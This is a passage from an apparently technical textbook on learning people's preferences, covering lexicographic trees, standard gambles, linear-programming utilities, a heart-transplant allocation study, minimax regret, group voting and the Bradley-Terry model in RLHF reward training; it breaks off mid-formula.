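A shop may know what people bought but not what they turned down. Fargier, Gimenez and Mengin (2018), in *Learning Lexicographic Preference Trees from Positive Examples*, developed a method for this situation. They assume that the higher a product ranks in people's preferences, the more often it sells. To adapt one of their examples, suppose a dealer has sold 45 cars:

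| | Petrol | Electric |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 10 | 9 |
| Blue | 8 | 7 |
| Grey | 6 | 5 |

Red cars sold 19, blue cars 15 and grey cars 11, so the program ranks the colours in that order. It ranks petrol (24) above electric (21). To decide which attribute matters more, it compares cars that have the most popular value of one attribute but not of the other. The red electric car sold 9, while the blue and grey petrol cars sold an average of 7, so the program treats colour as more important. The resulting tree ranks all six cars in order of sales.

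The best tree is the one that gives the sold items the highest average rank. Fargier, Gimenez and colleagues (2022), in *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences*, proved that a program can find it in polynomial time if the order of importance and the preferred values are the same for all outcomes. For yes-or-no attributes, the program only has to count how many buyers chose each value. If 90% of buyers chose air conditioning and 60% chose a sunroof, air conditioning comes above the sunroof. Each attribute contributes separately to the average rank, so the program can score the attributes one by one and sort them. This makes the problem much easier than finding the tree that contradicts the fewest comparisons.

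The number of sales needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of attributes. By Fargier and colleagues' formula, roughly 50,000 sales are enough for 20 yes-or-no attributes, and roughly 80,000 for 1,000. With that many sales, there is a 95% chance that the learned ordering places sold items, on average, no more than 5% of the list below their true rank. But if a tree can treat pairs of attributes as one, their method has to try every way of pairing up the attributes, and for 20 attributes there are almost 24 billion. Fargier and colleagues suspect that finding the best tree is NP-hard in general.

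Sales are also an imperfect sign of preference. If the dealer had only red cars in stock for half the year, the program would rate colour as very important to buyers. Because the records mix many people's tastes, Fargier and colleagues suggest sorting the sales into clusters first, so that each tree describes buyers with similar preferences.

### Asking for numbers with gambles

The 89 questions that identify a simple lexicographic tree cannot show whether the person has lexicographic preferences. Suppose a shopper adds up scores, with 5 for a laptop, 4 for yellow and 3 for a DVD writer. She answers all of the questions as if she had a tree with type first, then colour, then drive. The tree predicts that she would choose a black laptop with a reader over a yellow desktop with a writer, but she would choose the desktop, by 7 points to 5. The agent can discover this only by asking her to weigh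 one attribute against several others, or by asking for numerical scores.

The classic way to measure utilities is the *standard gamble*, the method that placed Bangkok's utility three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Health researchers use it to measure how bad people consider an illness. They ask a patient to imagine a treatment that would either restore full health or kill her. If she would accept a 10% risk of death but no more, the researchers give life with the illness a utility of 0.9, on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for full health.

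The calculation assumes that people weight outcomes by their probabilities, and many experiments have shown that they don't. They tend to give too much weight to certainty and too little to high probabilities. According to a formula that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman fitted to people's choices in 1992, a typical person treats a 75% chance of a prize as if it were about 57%. If the traveller is typical, she is indifferent at p = 3/4 because Bangkok's utility is really about 0.57, and the standard gamble overstates it by about a third.

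Loss aversion can add to this bias. The traveller may think of the certain trip to Bangkok as already hers and of Amsterdam as a loss, and so demand better odds before she gambles. The form of the question also affects people's answers. In 1985 John Hershey and Paul Schoemaker had people find the same point of indifference by adjusting the sure amount and by adjusting the odds, and the answers differed systematically.

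In 1996, Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe proposed asking people to compare two gambles with the same odds, so that any distortion of the probabilities affects both gambles equally and cancels out. But each question builds on the previous answer, so an early mistake carries over to later questions.

### Finding utilities by linear programming

An agent that only has to rank certain outcomes can avoid gambles, because any set of scores that produces the right ranking will do. Bigot, Fargier and colleagues (2012), in *Using and Learning GAI-Decompositions for Representing Ordinal Rankings*, showed how to learn a generalised additive utility from comparisons alone. Each comparison becomes an inequality. Suppose a diner's utility is the sum of one score for the main course and wine together and another for the main course and condiment. If she prefers beef to fish when both come with red wine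 and mustard, then

s(beef, red) + s(beef, mustard) ≥ s(fish, red) + s(fish, mustard) + σ.

Here σ can be any fixed positive number, because multiplying all the scores by the same positive amount leaves the ranking unchanged. If she finds two dinners equally good, the agent writes an equation instead. *Linear programming* is a standard technique for finding numbers that satisfy such conditions, and it takes polynomial time.

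The diner might also prefer fish to beef when both come with white wine and lemon. A plain additive utility cannot fit both preferences, but the two overlapping scores can.

The agent doesn't need to know which attributes belong together. It sets a limit k on the size of the groups and includes an unknown score for every combination of values in every group up to that size. For 20 yes-or-no attributes, this gives 800 unknowns if k is 2 and 9,920 if k is 3. The VC dimension is at most one more than the number of unknowns, so for a fixed k the number of examples needed also grows polynomially with the number of attributes. With 1,000 attributes, however, even a k of 2 gives two million unknowns.

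Linear programming works for comparisons between any two outcomes, however many attributes they differ in, which is a clear advantage over fitting a CP-net. But the agent may later need a lot of computation to choose an outcome, since finding the best one under a generalised additive utility can be NP-hard.

Mistakes cause less trouble here too. If no scores satisfy all the inequalities, the program can allow each one to fall short by some amount and minimise the total shortfall, which is still a linear programming problem. Minimising the *number* of contradicted comparisons is NP-hard, for the same reason as with lexicographic trees. The two aims can lead to different results, because contradicting many comparisons slightly may give a smaller total shortfall than contradicting one badly.

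Bigot and colleagues suggest starting with k = 1 and increasing it until the utility fits the examples well. An agent that required a perfect fit might choose a large k just to fit the person's mistakes.

### How each answer narrows down the weights

In a *linear* utility, each attribute is an amount, and its score is that amount multiplied by a fixed weight. The weights can be scaled to add up to 1, so with two attributes there is only one weight to learn.

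Suppose someone is comparing two ways of running a transplant system. Policy A is better on years of life gained, by 20% of the possible range. Policy B is better on survival among waiting patients, by 30% of the range. If w is the weight on life years, she prefers A when

0.2w > 0.3(1 − w), or w > 0.6.

If she chooses A, the agent can rule out every weight below 0.6. It can then construct another pair of policies that splits the remaining weights at 0.8, and so on. With three attributes, the possible weights form a triangle, and each answer cuts off part of it along a straight line. With more attributes, the shape has more dimensions, and each answer cuts it along a flat surface.

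In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues proved a lower bound on the number of comparisons this takes. To learn the utility of every outcome to within ε, the agent must be able to tell apart any two sets of weights whose utilities differ by more than 2ε for some outcome. With d attributes, there can be at least a constant times (1/ε)^(d−1) sets that it must tell apart. Each answer (A, B or a tie) can at most triple the number of sets it can distinguish, so in the worst case the number of questions grows at least in proportion to d log(1/ε). With six attributes, halving the permitted error raises the bound by only about three questions.

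### What should a heart transplant system achieve?

US officials are reviewing the rules for deciding who gets a donated heart. Earlier studies of organ allocation usually asked people which of two patients should come first. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that this confuses means with ends. They asked people to compare the results of whole policies and had a computer work out which patients to choose.

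Each policy had six results: years of life gained per donated heart, one-year survival among patients who don't get a transplant, the share of patients who get one within a year, transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups, and the distance hearts travel. The two groups are patients from poor communities and patients whose blood type or antibodies make it hard to find a match. In one question, policy B gained 10.4 years of life per heart, compared with 9.7 for policy A. Under B, 67.4% of waiting patients survived the year, compared with 53.5% under A. But 57.2% of patients from poor communities got transplants under B, compared with 62.6% under A.

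#### Why linear weights?

It would be safer to assume only that people's utilities are *monotone*, meaning that improving one result never makes a policy worse. But Zilberstein and colleagues proved that, under this assumption alone, even finding the policy with the highest total utility for two people can require communication that grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

The proof uses policies that do well on exactly half of the objectives and score zero on the rest. None of these policies is at least as good as another on every objective, so a person's opinion of the others can't be inferred from their opinion of one. If two people each find some of these policies acceptable, they may have to go through a large part of the list to find one they both accept. There are 184,756 such policies with twenty objectives but only 20 with six, so this proof doesn't show that a richer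 model would have been impractical for hearts.

#### Two phases of questions

Zilberstein and colleagues' algorithm begins with up to 30 questions that narrow the possible weights. For each question, it finds a central point among the weights still possible. It then constructs two policies that would be equally good at that point and differ in the direction where the weights are most uncertain. This works quickly at first but can stall, and nobody can say in advance how many questions it will need.

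The second phase guarantees that the algorithm will finish. It starts with a list of millions of candidate policies, spread so densely that one of them must be close to the person's ideal. The policies are all scaled to the same overall size, so the one she likes best has its six results in the same proportions as her weights. Finding her favourite policy therefore reveals the weights. The algorithm removes every candidate that her earlier answers rule out, then has her sort a small random sample by comparing pairs. From that order it can infer that many other candidates cannot be her favourite, and it repeats the process until few are left. The expected number of questions is at most proportional to

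d² log²(1/ε) log(d log(1/ε)), plus the 30 from the first phase.

This is well above the lower bound, but the algorithm did better in simulations than the formula suggests. With six objectives, it needed fewer questions than either phase alone and about as many as another method whose guarantee is close to the lower bound. When the simulated answers contained errors, its weights were 30% more accurate than the other method's.

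#### The user study

Twenty-six people from academic communities completed the questions, answering between 17 and 74 comparisons each, with an average of 39.8. Another 22 people gave up after 8.3 questions on average, and the results exclude them. Many volunteers evidently won't tolerate forty comparisons of six-part policies. Fourteen of the 26 had doctorates, so their weights may not represent those of the public, patients or surgeons.

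On average, participants gave a weight of 0.37 to years of life gained and 0.28 to survival on the waiting list. They gave 0.12 to the overall transplant rate, 0.10 and 0.09 to the rates for the two disadvantaged groups, and 0.04 to travel distance.

Each participant then answered ten more randomly chosen comparisons that the algorithm had not used. The learned weights predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80.0% excluding the 12 answers of "too close to call". Zilberstein and colleagues also report 93.6% when they don't count errors on pairs whose utilities differ by 0.1 or less. Most errors were therefore on pairs with similar utilities, but an agent still has to choose between the two policies in such a pair.

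Language models were also given the participants' earlier answers and written explanations, to see whether the linear model was missing something. For the thirteen people who had written explanations, the linear utilities predicted 82.3% of the new answers. The best language model, GPT-6 Luna, predicted 73.1% on its own and 79.2% when the prompt included the linear model's weights and prediction. A combined method, which used the language model only for close calls, predicted at most 77.7%.

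The test covered only 130 answers, so the gap between 82.3% and 79.2% is four answers. Two of the three language models, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and GPT-5.4 mini, were also small. Still, the models were prompted to override the linear prediction when a participant's explanations contradicted it, and doing so did not improve any model's accuracy.

#### From weights to a policy

Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the participants' weights and trained a program to allocate hearts accordingly, using records from January to March 2019. They then simulated April to December 2019 under four policies:

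| | Current rules | Most life years first | Learned weights | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Transplant rate, poor communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Average utility | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
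| Share of the best possible utility | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The last row shows each policy's utility as a percentage of the utility of an ideal allocation, which a program calculated knowing every donor and patient who would appear. Under the participants' average weights, the current rules achieve 66% of the ideal utility and the new policy achieves 95%.

Most of that improvement doesn't depend on the details of people's preferences. Giving each heart to the patient who would gain the most years achieves 92%. The elicited weights add three percentage points, mainly by raising the transplant rates of the disadvantaged groups. The years gained are estimates from a statistical model, since nobody knows how long patients would have lived under a different allocation.

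The ratios depend on where the utility scale's zero is set, which is arbitrary. Adding 0.5 to every score would raise the ratios from 0.66 to 0.84 and from 0.95 to 0.97 without affecting any preference. The order of the four policies is more informative than the ratios.

### Do people think in weights?

A linear utility may predict people's choices without describing how they make them. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a donated kidney. Participants discussed which facts about patients mattered, then chose between two patients in each of three cases and explained their reasons. Two of the cases came from Boerstler and colleagues' study, in which people had often changed their answers. These cases also divided the interview participants, 14 to 6 and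 12 to 8.

Half of the participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Four counted time on the waiting list only once it reached 5 to 10 years, the range the interviewers had given for average survival on dialysis. Three cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. A linear utility can't represent either rule, because it gives each additional year or dependent the same value. An additive utility can, for example by giving every waiting time under five years the same score. But the agent then has to learn a curve for each attribute instead of one weight, which takes more questions.

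Some of the rules also cause problems for additive utilities. Seven people ignored small differences in things they otherwise cared about. Tversky designed his gambles to exploit this habit, which can produce cyclic preferences that no utility function can represent. Others used some facts only to break ties, which is closer to a lexicographic tree. Some held past behaviour against a patient, which Keswani and colleagues find hard to express as a benefit to be maximised. Four people changed their minds during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements. Thirteen thought AI could be useful for allocating kidneys, but 17 urged caution.

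The interviews don't refute the heart study. They were about individual patients, and people may find it more natural to use weights when they compare survival rates for a whole country. People's accounts of their reasoning may also differ from how they choose. And a linear utility can predict most choices of someone who uses a threshold, as long as few options fall near the threshold.

The heart study doesn't show how much its participants departed from linear weights. The learned utilities got about a fifth of the clear preferences wrong, which could be because participants used thresholds or because they would have answered differently on another day. Boerstler and colleagues' participants departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time in hard cases, so inconsistency alone could explain many of these errors. Repeating some of the ten final comparisons would have helped to separate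 the two explanations.

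## Can an agent choose well without the complete ordering?

Zilberstein and colleagues asked each participant about forty questions because they wanted weights that could rank any policy a computer might propose. An agent that only has to pick one option from a list can often stop asking much sooner, even though many different weights still fit the person's answers.

Suppose an agent is choosing a flat for someone who cares about location and size. Three flats are available, with marks out of ten:

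| Flat | Location | Size |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 10 |
| C | 7 | 7 |

Her utility for a flat is w times its location mark plus (1 − w) times its size mark. A is therefore worth 2 + 8w, B is worth 10 − 8w, and C is worth 7 whatever w is. The agent knows only that w is between 0.2 and 0.8. A is the best flat if w is 0.8, B if it is 0.2, and C if it is 0.5.

### Limiting the worst loss

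The *regret* of an option is how much less it is worth to her than the best option available. Its *maximum regret* is the largest regret it could have, given what the agent knows. If U is the set of utility functions that fit her answers so far, then

MR(x) = max [u(y) − u(x)] over every u in U and every available option y.

The *minimax regret* rule is to pick the option whose maximum regret is smallest. The statistician Leonard Savage introduced it for people who cannot say how likely different events are. Computer scientists later applied it to agents that are unsure what someone prefers.

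The table shows the maximum regret of each flat as the agent asks questions.

| What the agent knows | Range of w | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 0.2 to 0.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| She prefers A to B | 0.5 to 0.8 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| She prefers A to B and A to C | 0.625 to 0.8 | 0 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| She prefers A to B and C to A | 0.5 to 0.625 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

At the start, the agent would choose C. The most she could lose from this choice is 1.4 points, which happens if w is 0.8, when A would have been worth 8.4, or if w is 0.2, when B would have been better.

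If she says she prefers A to B, then w must be at least 0.5. A's maximum regret falls to 1.0, because at w = 0.5 A is worth 6 points and C is worth 7. C's maximum regret is 1.4, so the agent now favours A. It then asks her to compare A with C. She prefers A if w is above 0.625 and C if it is below, so either answer reduces the maximum regret of one flat to zero. The agent can then stop asking, although it knows w only to within a range.

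These answers also show how she ranks the three flats, but the same two questions would be enough to find her favourite if the list had fifty more flats, each worse than C in both location and size.

The agent can also stop asking before the maximum regret reaches zero. *RIGA* (2023) describes the usual procedure, in which the agent asks questions until the smallest maximum regret falls below a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of zero, the person gets her favourite option. With a tolerance of 1.5 points, this agent would take C without asking anything.

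### Picking the next question

Comparing A with B first limits her loss to 1.0 point, whatever she answers. If the agent compares A with C first and she prefers A, it can stop there. But if she prefers C, she might still like B better, so she could still lose up to 1.4 points until the agent asks about B. Comparing A with B is therefore safer if the agent can ask only one question.

Working this out is easy for three flats but can be very hard in general. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) proves that, for a questionnaire fixed in advance, just calculating how much regret it could leave is NP-hard, even with only two options to recommend. Most agents therefore use a rule of thumb. A common one is to ask about the option the agent would currently recommend and the alternative that could leave the most regret if passed over.

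Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, tested this rule on simulated customers who wanted to rent a car or buy a house. The cars had 26 attributes and about 62 billion possible combinations, and the houses had 20 attributes and about 48 million. Each customer's utility was generalised additive, meaning that it was the sum of scores for small groups of attributes. The agent started with an upper and a lower limit for each score, and in each question it asked whether one score was above the midpoint of its range.

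For the cars, the maximum regret started at about 18% of the best car's utility. It fell below 2% after 80 questions and almost to zero after 160. For the houses, it fell from 40% to under 5% in about 120 questions. These are averages over 45 simulated customers.

The agent did much worse if it always asked about the score with the widest range. For the houses, which had 160 unknown scores, this method is guaranteed to at least halve an upper limit on the regret every 160 questions, but it wastes questions on combinations that nobody sells.

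The agent also has to recalculate the maximum regret after each answer, and with 62 billion cars it cannot check every rival. Boutilier and colleagues' program starts with a short list of rivals and finds the car with the smallest maximum regret against them. It then searches for the rival that gives this car the most regret, adds it to the list and repeats both steps. When the search finds no rival that gives more regret than those already on the list, the answer is exact. This took 63 rivals and 15 seconds for the cars, and seven rivals and half a second for the houses.

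In a series of questions about cars, the exact calculation took an average of 83 seconds per question. Cutting it off after five seconds hardly changed how quickly the regret fell. A simpler method is to ask about the cars that would be best if the scores were all at their upper limits or all at their lower limits. This took a tenth of a second and worked nearly as well.

Boutilier and colleagues concede that 160 questions may be too many for an ordinary purchase, but think they are reasonable when the stakes are high. Their simulated customers answered every question correctly, whereas a real customer would have to answer most of them as standard gambles, which distort people's answers.

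### Using probabilities instead

Minimax regret ignores how likely each w in the range is. A *Bayesian* agent starts with a probability distribution over utility functions and recommends the option with the highest expected utility. After each answer, it raises the probability of the utility functions that made that answer likely and lowers the rest.

Suppose every w between 0.2 and 0.8 is equally likely. The average w is 0.5, so A and B each have an expected utility of 6 and C has 7. The agent would again choose C. To decide whether to ask a question, it calculates the question's *expected value of information*, which is how much the answer would improve its recommendation on average.

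- **A or B?** If she says A, the average w rises to 0.65 and A's expected utility to 7.2. By symmetry, B reaches 7.2 if she says B. The question is worth 7.2 − 7 = 0.2 points.
- **A or C?** There is a 29% chance that she says A, whose expected utility is then 7.7. Otherwise the agent stays with C at 7. The average is 7.204, so the question is worth 0.204 points.

The Bayesian agent would therefore narrowly prefer to ask about A and C, while an agent seeking the best guarantee from one question would ask about A and B.

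The same calculation shows when the agent should stop asking questions. If the agent knew w exactly, it could choose a flat worth 7.41 points on average, which is 0.41 more than C, so no series of questions can be worth more than 0.41 points. If answering even one question bothers her as much as losing half a point, the agent should choose C without asking any.

Agents usually calculate the value of one question at a time. This can make them stop asking too early, because a question that is worthless by itself may be useful with a follow-up. Planning a whole series of questions avoids this but is impractical except for very small problems.

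Choosing even one question can take a lot of computation, because the agent has to update its beliefs and re-evaluate every option for each possible answer to each possible question. *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) reports that the exact calculation took half an hour for a list of 187 options and two weeks for a list of 506.

The main practical advantage of probabilities is that they let the agent allow for mistakes. Suppose she answers wrongly 10% of the time and says she prefers A to C. A Bayesian agent puts the chance that she really does at 79%, and later answers can still change that estimate. An agent that uses regret in the standard way permanently rules out every w below 0.625. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, call this difficulty with errors the main limitation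 of minimax regret.

### Recommendations that are also questions

Online shops usually show a customer several products at once. The shop learns something about her tastes from the one she chooses, and she may also buy it. This seems to force the shop to compromise between showing products she will like and showing products that reveal the most about her tastes.

With the three flats, the agent doesn't have to compromise, because A and B are both the best pair to offer and the best question to ask under minimax regret. If the agent lets her choose between them, she can lose at most 1.0 point, at w = 0.5. If it offers C with either of the others, she could lose 1.4 points. The best pair therefore leaves out C, even though C is the best single recommendation.

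Viappiani and Boutilier proved that if people choose without error, the best set of options of a given size to recommend is also the best set to ask them to choose from, under both minimax regret and expected utility. For any question, the agent would recommend some option after each possible answer. If it shows the person all those options instead, she can pick the one she likes best, so she does at least as well as if she had answered the question and accepted the agent's choice. No question can therefore do better than the best set of recommendations.

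The result saves a lot of computing, because finding a good set of recommendations is easier than working out the value of a question. The agent can also improve a set by repeating the step in the proof, replacing each option with whatever it would recommend if she picked that option, until the set stops changing. This took 0.15 seconds for the list of 187 options and 0.05 seconds for the list of 506. But the procedure can get stuck. An agent that uses minimax regret and starts with A and C would recommend A if she picked A and C if she picked C, so it would never find the better pair, A and B.

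Another fast method builds the set one option at a time, always adding the one that helps most. For a Bayesian agent, this guarantees at least 75% of the highest possible expected utility for pairs, and at least 63% for larger sets. These percentages include the utility she would get without any question, so the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. In the example, giving her C without asking anything achieves 97% of the expected utility of asking the best single question.

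The result still holds, with a small change, if she sometimes errs and picks each wrong option with the same small probability. If her errors instead follow the Bradley-Terry model, the best pair to recommend may not be the best pair to ask her about, but the loss from asking about it is small. If two flats differed in utility by the largest possible loss, the difference would be so slight that she would pick the worse flat 43% of the time.

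Showing people the options with the highest individual scores can serve them worse than showing a more varied set. Viappiani and Boutilier give an example with four laptops. Two have a good balance of speed and battery life, one is very fast but has terrible battery life, and one has excellent battery life but is terribly slow. Half the customers care only about speed and half only about battery life. The balanced laptops have the highest expected utility, 0.55 each. But customers get an average utility of 0.6 when they can choose between the two balanced laptops and 1.0 when they can choose between the two extreme ones.

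They also simulated students looking through 187 real rental listings, three at a time. When the agent chose each set by minimax regret, its top recommendation was the student's true favourite after about 25 questions on average. Proving this took about 35 questions, so the last ten or so did not change the agent's choice. When the agent instead showed the three listings with the lowest individual regret, it needed about 50 questions for a proof, and for the first 35 it did no better than with random listings.

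### When a group has to choose

An agent choosing for a group can often stop asking early too. Suppose nine colleagues are voting on a restaurant, and after seven votes the Thai restaurant has four, the Indian three and the Italian none. The Thai and Indian restaurants are *possible winners*, because each would win under some combination of the last two votes. If the eighth person votes Thai, the Thai restaurant becomes a *necessary winner*, meaning it will win however the ninth person votes, so the agent doesn't need to ask them. Pini, Rossi and colleagues (2010) extend these definitions to people who cannot rank some of the options in *Incompleteness and incomparability in preference aggregation*. The agent can stop once every possible winner is also a necessary winner.

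This is easy to check when each person has one vote and the option with the most votes wins. It is much harder under the single transferable vote, in which people rank the options and the one with the fewest first places is repeatedly eliminated until another has a majority. With no limit on the number of options, deciding whether a given option can still win is NP-complete. If the number is fixed, the agent can try every combination of rankings in polynomial time, but this soon becomes impractical as the number of options grows. Ten people can produce 3,003 different sets of rankings of three options, 93 million of four and about 250 trillion of five.

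Pini and colleagues found a fast test for voting rules in which the group's ranking of two options depends only on how its members rank those two, so the agent can examine one pair at a time. They acknowledge that this is a strong requirement on a voting rule. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for three or more options can meet it along with a few other basic fairness conditions.

#### Whole rankings or single comparisons

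The kind of question an agent asks also affects how hard it is to tell when it can stop asking. Walsh (2009), in *Complexity of Terminating Preference Elicitation*, studied knockout votes, in which options meet in pairs and the majority's choice goes through to the next round. Some voters have more votes than others, as at a shareholders' meeting. Checking whether the result is already certain takes polynomial time if the agent asks one voter at a time for a complete ranking, but it is NP-hard with four or more options if the agent collects single comparisons from different voters.

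To see why, suppose A meets B, the winner meets C, and the winner of that meets D. Walsh arranges the votes so that A would beat C, so C can win only if B beats A and then loses to C. The agent knows that a group of shareholders all rank A above C, but it doesn't yet know most of their other preferences. Anyone in this group who ranks B above A must also rank B above C, by transitivity. Each of them can therefore help B beat A or help C beat B, but not both, and each result needs at least half of the group's votes. This means C can win only if the group splits into two halves with equal votes. Shareholders with 3, 5 and 8 votes can split this way, but shareholders with 3, 6 and 7 cannot. Finding out whether a long list of large numbers can be split equally is a well-known NP-hard problem.

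Walsh suggests that this difficulty could be a reason to ask for whole rankings. But ranking four options can take five comparisons, some of which may not affect the result, and people's time usually matters more than a computer's. The difficulty also disappears when everyone has one vote and the number of options is fixed. It disappears too if preferences are single-peaked, because the middle voter's favourite then beats every other option and must win the knockout.

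#### Choosing before the winner is certain

Knowing the possible and necessary winners isn't enough for a group that has to decide now. *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice* (Lu and Boutilier, 2020) uses minimax regret to make the choice.

Suppose three friends are choosing a film, and each gives two points to their first choice and one to their second. Ann ranks the films X, Y, Z and Ben ranks them Y, X, Z, so X and Y have three points each. Cal has said only that he prefers X to Z. If his full ranking is Y, X, Z, then Y beats X by one point. If it is X, Z, Y, then X beats Y by two. Either film could win, but X has a maximum regret of one point and Y has a maximum regret of two, so the friends should choose X. If there is time for another question, they should ask Cal to compare X and Y, because the one he prefers will win.

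Lu and Boutilier choose questions this way, by comparing the current choice with its most threatening rival. In their experiments on random and real data, the method gave good and often optimal results when voters had expressed only a fairly small part of their preferences. The calculations take polynomial time for points systems like this one but are intractable for some other rules, including one that elects whichever option wins the most head-to-head contests. In the worst case, many voting rules still require a lot of information from voters.

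### How partial knowledge can mislead

A maximum regret of zero guarantees the best choice only if the person's true utility function is among those the agent considers. Suppose the woman looking for a flat values high marks disproportionately, so that her utility is a weighted sum of the squared marks. With a weight w of 0.48 on location, B is worth 53.9 to her, A 50.1 and C 49. An agent that assumes the marks are not squared asks her to compare A and C, and she truthfully says she prefers A. The agent infers that w is at least 0.625, concludes that A must be the best flat and stops, although she prefers B.

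Comparing A with B would have exposed the problem, but Boutilier and colleagues' methods never include a question whose answer could contradict earlier answers. The researchers also suggest treating "I don't know" as a sign that two options are nearly equal in utility, which would be wrong for someone who finds them incomparable.

#### Too much caution

Critics of minimax regret say that it is too sensitive to unlikely cases. Suppose the agent knows that she prefers A to B, and that nine in ten people who share this preference have a w below 0.6. C is better than A for all of those people, yet the rule picks A because her w might be 0.8.

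Boutilier and colleagues reply that reliable probabilities are often hard to get, and that a recommendation that is good on average is little comfort to someone for whom it turns out badly. They mention that companies using automated purchasing systems wanted a guaranteed limit on how much money they might lose by not choosing the best option. They add that a few good questions usually make the maximum regret so small that caution hardly matters. That is a good answer when the agent can ask more questions, but when it can't, and it has good evidence about what people usually want, expected utility seems the better guide.

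An agent that minimizes maximum regret can also change its choice because of an option it doesn't choose. Suppose the agent knows that she prefers A to B and is about to choose A, when flat D comes on the market, with 5 for location and 10 for size. D would be worth 7.5 if w were 0.5, which raises A's maximum regret from 1.0 to 1.5. The maximum regret is still 1.4 for C and is 2.4 for D, so the agent switches from A to C. An agent that maximizes expected utility would never switch for this reason, because the arrival of D doesn't affect how A compares with C.

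#### New options

An agent that learned only enough for one choice may have to ask more questions when the options change. Suppose she has said that she prefers A to both B and C, so w is between 0.625 and 0.8. Then flat E appears, with 9 for location and 5 for size. E is better than A if w is below 0.75, but the agent doesn't know whether it is. From her earlier answers, the agent can be sure that she loses at most 0.2 points if it chooses E, but it has to ask another question to be certain which flat is best.

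If new flats keep appearing, learning w accurately at the start may take fewer questions overall. Six comparisons that each halve the range of possible values would narrow it from 0.6 to less than 0.01, though the last few would be between flats the person likes almost equally, and people answer those least consistently.

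## What do language models learn when trained on human comparisons?

An agent choosing a flat can question one person about a short list, but developers of language models want a single model to give good replies to millions of people, and the possible replies are too many to list. A program can often check an answer in mathematics or code, but not whether a letter of condolence has the right tone. For tasks like writing that letter, developers use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model on people's comparisons of its outputs.

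### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF has three steps:

1. The language model writes two replies to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers repeat this with many prompts and many people.
2. They train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict these choices. It reads a prompt and a reply and gives the reply a score.
3. They train the language model to write replies that get high scores.

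In the second step, developers usually fit the Bradley-Terry model, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. If the reward model scores the chosen reply at 1.2 and the other at 0.7, the formula gives the person's choice a probability of 0.62. Training adjusts the reward model to raise that probability, which would reach 0.88 if the gap grew to 2 points. Because the same reward model scores every reply, each comparison also affects its scores for similar replies.

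In the third step, developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result gives each reply y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/λ),

where π₀(y) is the original model's probability of writing y and r(y) is the reply's score. Suppose the original model writes reply A 90% of the time and reply B 10% of the time, and B scores 2 points higher. With λ = 1, B's share rises to 45%. With λ = 0.5, it rises to 86%. A popular shortcut called *direct preference optimisation* uses this relation to train the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model.

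The reward model gives a number to every possible reply, so its ranking is complete and transitive, even for replies that nobody has compared. It cannot represent a cycle or a pair of incomparable replies. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that developers use the Bradley-Terry model because it is simple to train, and that using it does not commit them to the view that human values are literally a single number. Many scoring functions can fit the same comparisons, and they may disagree about replies unlike any in the data.

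### Why the hardness results for CP-nets don't carry over

Finding a CP-net that fits recorded comparisons is NP-hard, yet developers routinely train reward models on such data. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, used a set of about 80,000 comparisons. The two problems differ because the hardness proof is about finding a model in one particular format, while a reward model can be any function that its network can compute. A reward model only has to predict new comparisons well, not fit every recorded one or identify anyone's true preferences. Comparing two replies is also easy, since the model only has to score each one, whereas a CP-net may require a long search for improving flips.

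Training is not guaranteed to find a good reward model, though in practice it often does. Even with a good reward model, finding the highest-scoring reply is hard. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ strings of 100 words, and reinforcement learning only makes high-scoring ones more likely.

More computation also can't make up for missing evidence. A reward model trained on random examples would also fail to learn the preference of the shopper who wants a warranty only on laptops with ten particular features, if the examples almost never included such a laptop. A large network has an advantage with text because it has already learned from other writing which replies are similar. But if people's preferences depend on something that rarely appears in the comparisons, the network's predictions about it will be guesses.

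### When neither reply is better

People often see no difference between two replies. In Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two unnamed models, the typical pair of models ties in 11.4% of comparisons, and closely matched models tie in 21.1%, according to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026). Dropping the ties makes models look further apart than they are. If one model wins 50 comparisons, loses 30 and ties 20, its win rate is 62.5% without the ties and 60% if each tie counts as half a win.

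*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) notes that the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset excludes pairs of replies that people found indistinguishable, because the standard model cannot represent them. Reward models trained on people's ratings of the same collection of replies did much better than those trained on the comparisons, though ratings also contain more information than choices.

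Developers can instead add ties to the Bradley-Terry model. In a version that P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published in 1967,

P(A over B) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + k e^(s_B)),

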